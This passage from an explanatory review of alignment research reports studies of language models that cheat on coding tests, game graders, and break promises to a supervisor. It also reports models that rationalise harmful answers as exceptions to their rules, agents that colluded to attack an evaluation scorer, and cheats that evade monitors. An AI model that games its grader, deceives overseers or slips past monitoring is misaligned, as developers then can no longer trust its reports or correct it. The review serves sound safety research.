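They fine-tuned the model on these examples, once with the original system prompt and once without it. The model trained with the prompt cheated less on new problems of the same kind, while the one trained without it cheated significantly more than it had before training. The final answers were honest in both cases.

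This is probably because each example also contains the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning passages mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that one is wrong. The prompt tells the model to care about the tests. Training without that prompt teaches the model to think about them unasked, and these thoughts seem to lead to cheating on new problems.

GPT-4o-mini might also have picked up the tendency from patterns in its own text that no reader would notice. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o also cheated more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less. In every model, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it, so hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation.

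Turner sees this as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. A commenter replied that an update favours the easiest way of producing the same words, which may not be the computation that originally produced them. Others asked for a training run on the answers without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed this would be informative.

The labels were perfect only for the final code. Fine-tuning makes every word of a response more likely, so the model also learned to imitate the suspicious reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer also strengthens the reasoning before it, but it normally trains the model on a response using the same prompt that produced it. Azarbal and colleagues say their mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why today's leading models cheat. They tested it only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it.

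### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Two other groups did the reverse, adding a request for bad behaviour during training and removing it afterwards. They call this inoculation prompting.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then did the same on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the examples instead began with a prompt about capitals, it answered in Spanish without the capitals.

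Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to cheating in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2, a small open model, entirely on programs that passed the visible test without solving the problem. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained on the same answers with an ordinary prompt. With two of the four requests they tried, it also did better than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding a particular programming language, worked much less well.

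They found similar effects in three other settings, where the unwanted lesson was agreeing with users who are wrong, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, or writing hostile replies. Both papers used only supervised fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues also cite work from the same year by Azarbal and others, which found that a similar method can reduce cheating in reinforcement learning.

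Tan and colleagues suggest that when a prompt requests a behaviour, training answers that show it are less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let u be the model's general tendency to cheat and v the effect of the training prompt. The chance of cheating is 1 / (1 + e^−(u + v)) with the prompt and 1 / (1 + e^−u) without it. If u starts at −3, the model cheats about 5% of the time without a prompt. Every training example shows cheating. With a learning rate of 1, each example raises u by one minus the current chance of cheating, and raises v by the same amount if there is a prompt.

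| Prompt in training | Chance of cheating with that prompt, before training | Chance of cheating with no prompt, after 10 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 86% |
| Unrelated instruction (v = 0) | 5% | 48% |
| Request to cheat (v = 6) | 95% | 7% |

The three models learn from the same ten answers. The third already cheats when prompted to, so it learns very little from them. The protection wears off slowly, and after 1,000 updates this model cheats about a third of the time without the prompt. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in early experiments on code and hostile replies. They suspect that long training overrides how the model first interpreted the prompt.

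With REINFORCE, if cheating earns 1 and honesty 0, the average update is instead p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of cheating, because a model that rarely cheats rarely learns from it. The average update is the same at 5% and 95%, so the request to cheat offers no protection at first. It does later, because the updates grow for the model trained without the prompt and shrink for the one trained with it. After 100 average updates, the model trained without the prompt cheats more than 95% of the time, and the model trained with it cheats about 14% of the time once the prompt is removed.

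Some of the evidence fits this account. In four of the cases that Wichers and colleagues studied, prompts that drew out more bad behaviour before training tended to protect better against it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But none of the requests to cheat made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, and they still worked as inoculation. Small changes of wording could also have a large effect. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the habit of agreeing with users, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave".

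The meaning of the prompt seems to matter too. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish text in capitals. Using the Bob prompt during this training reduced the model's learned tendency to write in Spanish about as much as a direct request to speak Spanish did. The Alice prompt had a weaker effect on capitals.

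In MDP terms, the prompt is part of the state. When every training prompt includes a request to cheat, the model never visits states with an ordinary prompt during training, just as the agent trained in the corridor never visits states with the flag on the left. A policy can therefore be optimal on the training states and still do anything under an ordinary prompt. The model's behavior under ordinary prompts depends on how it generalizes from the training examples.

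### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves in many other contexts. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became more likely to express hostility towards people in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Tan and colleagues reproduced it with insecure code and with answers that cheat on their instructions. They also found it after training on odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the spread. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the prompt. With insecure code, a prompt that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similar one that only said the model writes code did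 not.

They suggest that the model detects malice in the training answers and shifts its whole character to match. If so, a prompt that already describes the assistant as malicious would account for the answers, and training would change the model less. The result for odd tastes is harder to explain this way, unless the model somehow associates those tastes with malice too.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied cheating in reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite this work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) as evidence that rewarding a model for openly cheating can make it misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. They think such a model has come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. They also list the work among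 the papers in which inoculation prompting only partly helped.

The differences between models are sometimes small. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on coding tasks. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, as did a comparison model that had not learned to cheat. The researchers suspected subtler effects, so they looked further and found that an internal feature linked to a toxic persona was more active in the cheating model.

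Inoculation may also hide a problem instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning it on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The model gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. The simple model above allows for something like this, because training on a request to cheat raises v as well as u, and a real model might respond to prompts that only resemble the request as it does to the request itself. A developer who tests the model with an ordinary prompt would miss the misalignment.

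Inoculation can have other drawbacks. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it made the model more likely to misbehave when a user asked for it. One of these also became more likely to answer harmful requests in general.

### One reward, two starting characters

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) provides the clearest comparison within reinforcement learning. It used the same rewards to train an ordinary copy of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and copies first trained to follow a written character with rules against causing harm, lying and gaming evaluations. The character also included a preference for America and for certain cheeses, which made it easy to check whether the model had learned the character at all.

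One experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests reworded as maths problems. The ordinary model's rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with the trained character had reached only 60% by then but had caught up by step 120. The delay didn't depend on the rule against harm, because a model trained on the character without that rule learned about as slowly.

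A second experiment rewarded cheating in coding tasks. The ordinary model's pass rate on test problems that can be passed only by cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the trained character also learned to cheat.

The reward therefore pushed the behaviour it targeted in the same direction in both kinds of model, but other behaviour differed. After training on harmful requests, the models with the trained character lied hardly more than before on a test of factual questions, unlike the ordinary model. After training on coding, they cheated less than the ordinary model on short writing tasks, as they had before the training.

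The reasoning behind the harmful answers differed too. In 92% of these answers, the models with the trained character argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. One called a makeshift blade "just a small weapon". The ordinary model often treated a request as a plain maths exercise. Training may have taught the models with the trained character to interpret their rules narrowly, which could affect how they apply those rules elsewhere.

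Khursheed and colleagues wrote versions of the character that gave different reasons for the same rules, or no reasons. The models could explain their choices with the reasons they had learned, but these made little difference to how they behaved after the harmful training. This result doesn't fit the idea that everything depends on how a model understands its behaviour. However, the model was fairly small, and one set of reasons was rather strange, deriving all the other rules from American interests. A larger model with more convincing reasons might respond differently.

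### Models that follow the grader

Experiments like these show that models can learn many different dispositions from the same reward, including a disposition to pursue reward itself. In 2025 Turner conceded that, because of pretraining, a model can think about graders from the start. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI set out to measure whether reinforcement learning leads models to act on such thoughts.

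They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To test this, they change the beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes too. They fine-tune two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences.

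The documents give two authorities opposing preferences. This matters because, in early trials, a model told about only one authority's preference tended to assume that others shared it. If such a model wrote code in the grader's preferred style, it might have been trying to please users.

If the grader's preferred style appears at rate p₁ in one copy and the same style appears at rate p₂ in the other, where the grader dislikes it, the measure is

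ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)).

Using log-odds instead of the plain difference allows for the fact that a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified that authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training and to the original model's tendency to favour the grader.

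They then applied the method to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned versions of each, covering three features of coding style and every pair of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences grew during the run. The balance between the other authorities changed much less, which suggests that the later copies weren't just better at learning from documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

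In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. In each row of the table, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards.

| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early copy breaks its promise | Late copy breaks its promise |
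|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early copy and 4.2 for the late one. The late copy's 87% is close to its rate before it read any documents, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. It became honest even though the documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A designer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model values keeping its word.

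The early copy broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more honest in general. This makes the individual rates harder to interpret, but it less easily explains the gap between the two rows. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the gap was again small for the early copy and large for the late copy.

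They also tested two models that had learned to cheat when Redwood Research trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference for one feature of style was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it was 15 points against 2. The cheats these models had learned weren't in the documents, so the training seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

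Following the grader and doing what the developers intend earn the same reward as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, as different goals did in the goal-misgeneralization games. The o3 results are evidence against assuming that a model will learn the harmless disposition, and Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to increase the grader's influence on a model's behaviour.

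*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (quoted in SC Magazine UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*).

### Stated reasoning as evidence of motive

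Researchers often infer a model's motives from its written reasoning, which can be incomplete. On Højmark and colleagues' own tests for reward-seeking, the early and late copies of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42%. The two copies wrote about graders at similar rates, but the promise test showed that one copy's behaviour depended much more than the other's on what graders reward.

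A model's reasoning can also lead it to a choice that suggests the wrong motive. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, but judged by its choice alone, it would have seemed loyal to users. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating preferences in the prompt, partly because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test. They acknowledge that their published transcripts are hand-picked, and the rates from the altered copies are stronger evidence.

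Khursheed and colleagues found a related problem: automated monitors caught fewer of the cheats by the models with a trained character than of those by the ordinary model. The arguments a model gives for an exception to its rules may show what it finds persuasive without showing what caused it to act. A model might also have learned to write such arguments only because they tended to come before rewarded answers.

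According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the representation helped produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake.

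Most of this evidence about leading models comes from the companies that train them. Outsiders can't repeat the o3 experiment because they don't have the intermediate copies, and Anthropic reported its internal measurements in its own system cards. Redwood's models are a partial check, since a different group trained them. METR adds some outside evidence about behaviour. It detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

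The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and the models didn't always recall the invented facts in more complex tasks. If a new model showed no pull towards the grader, a developer couldn't tell whether it was indifferent to reward or had failed to learn what the documents said.
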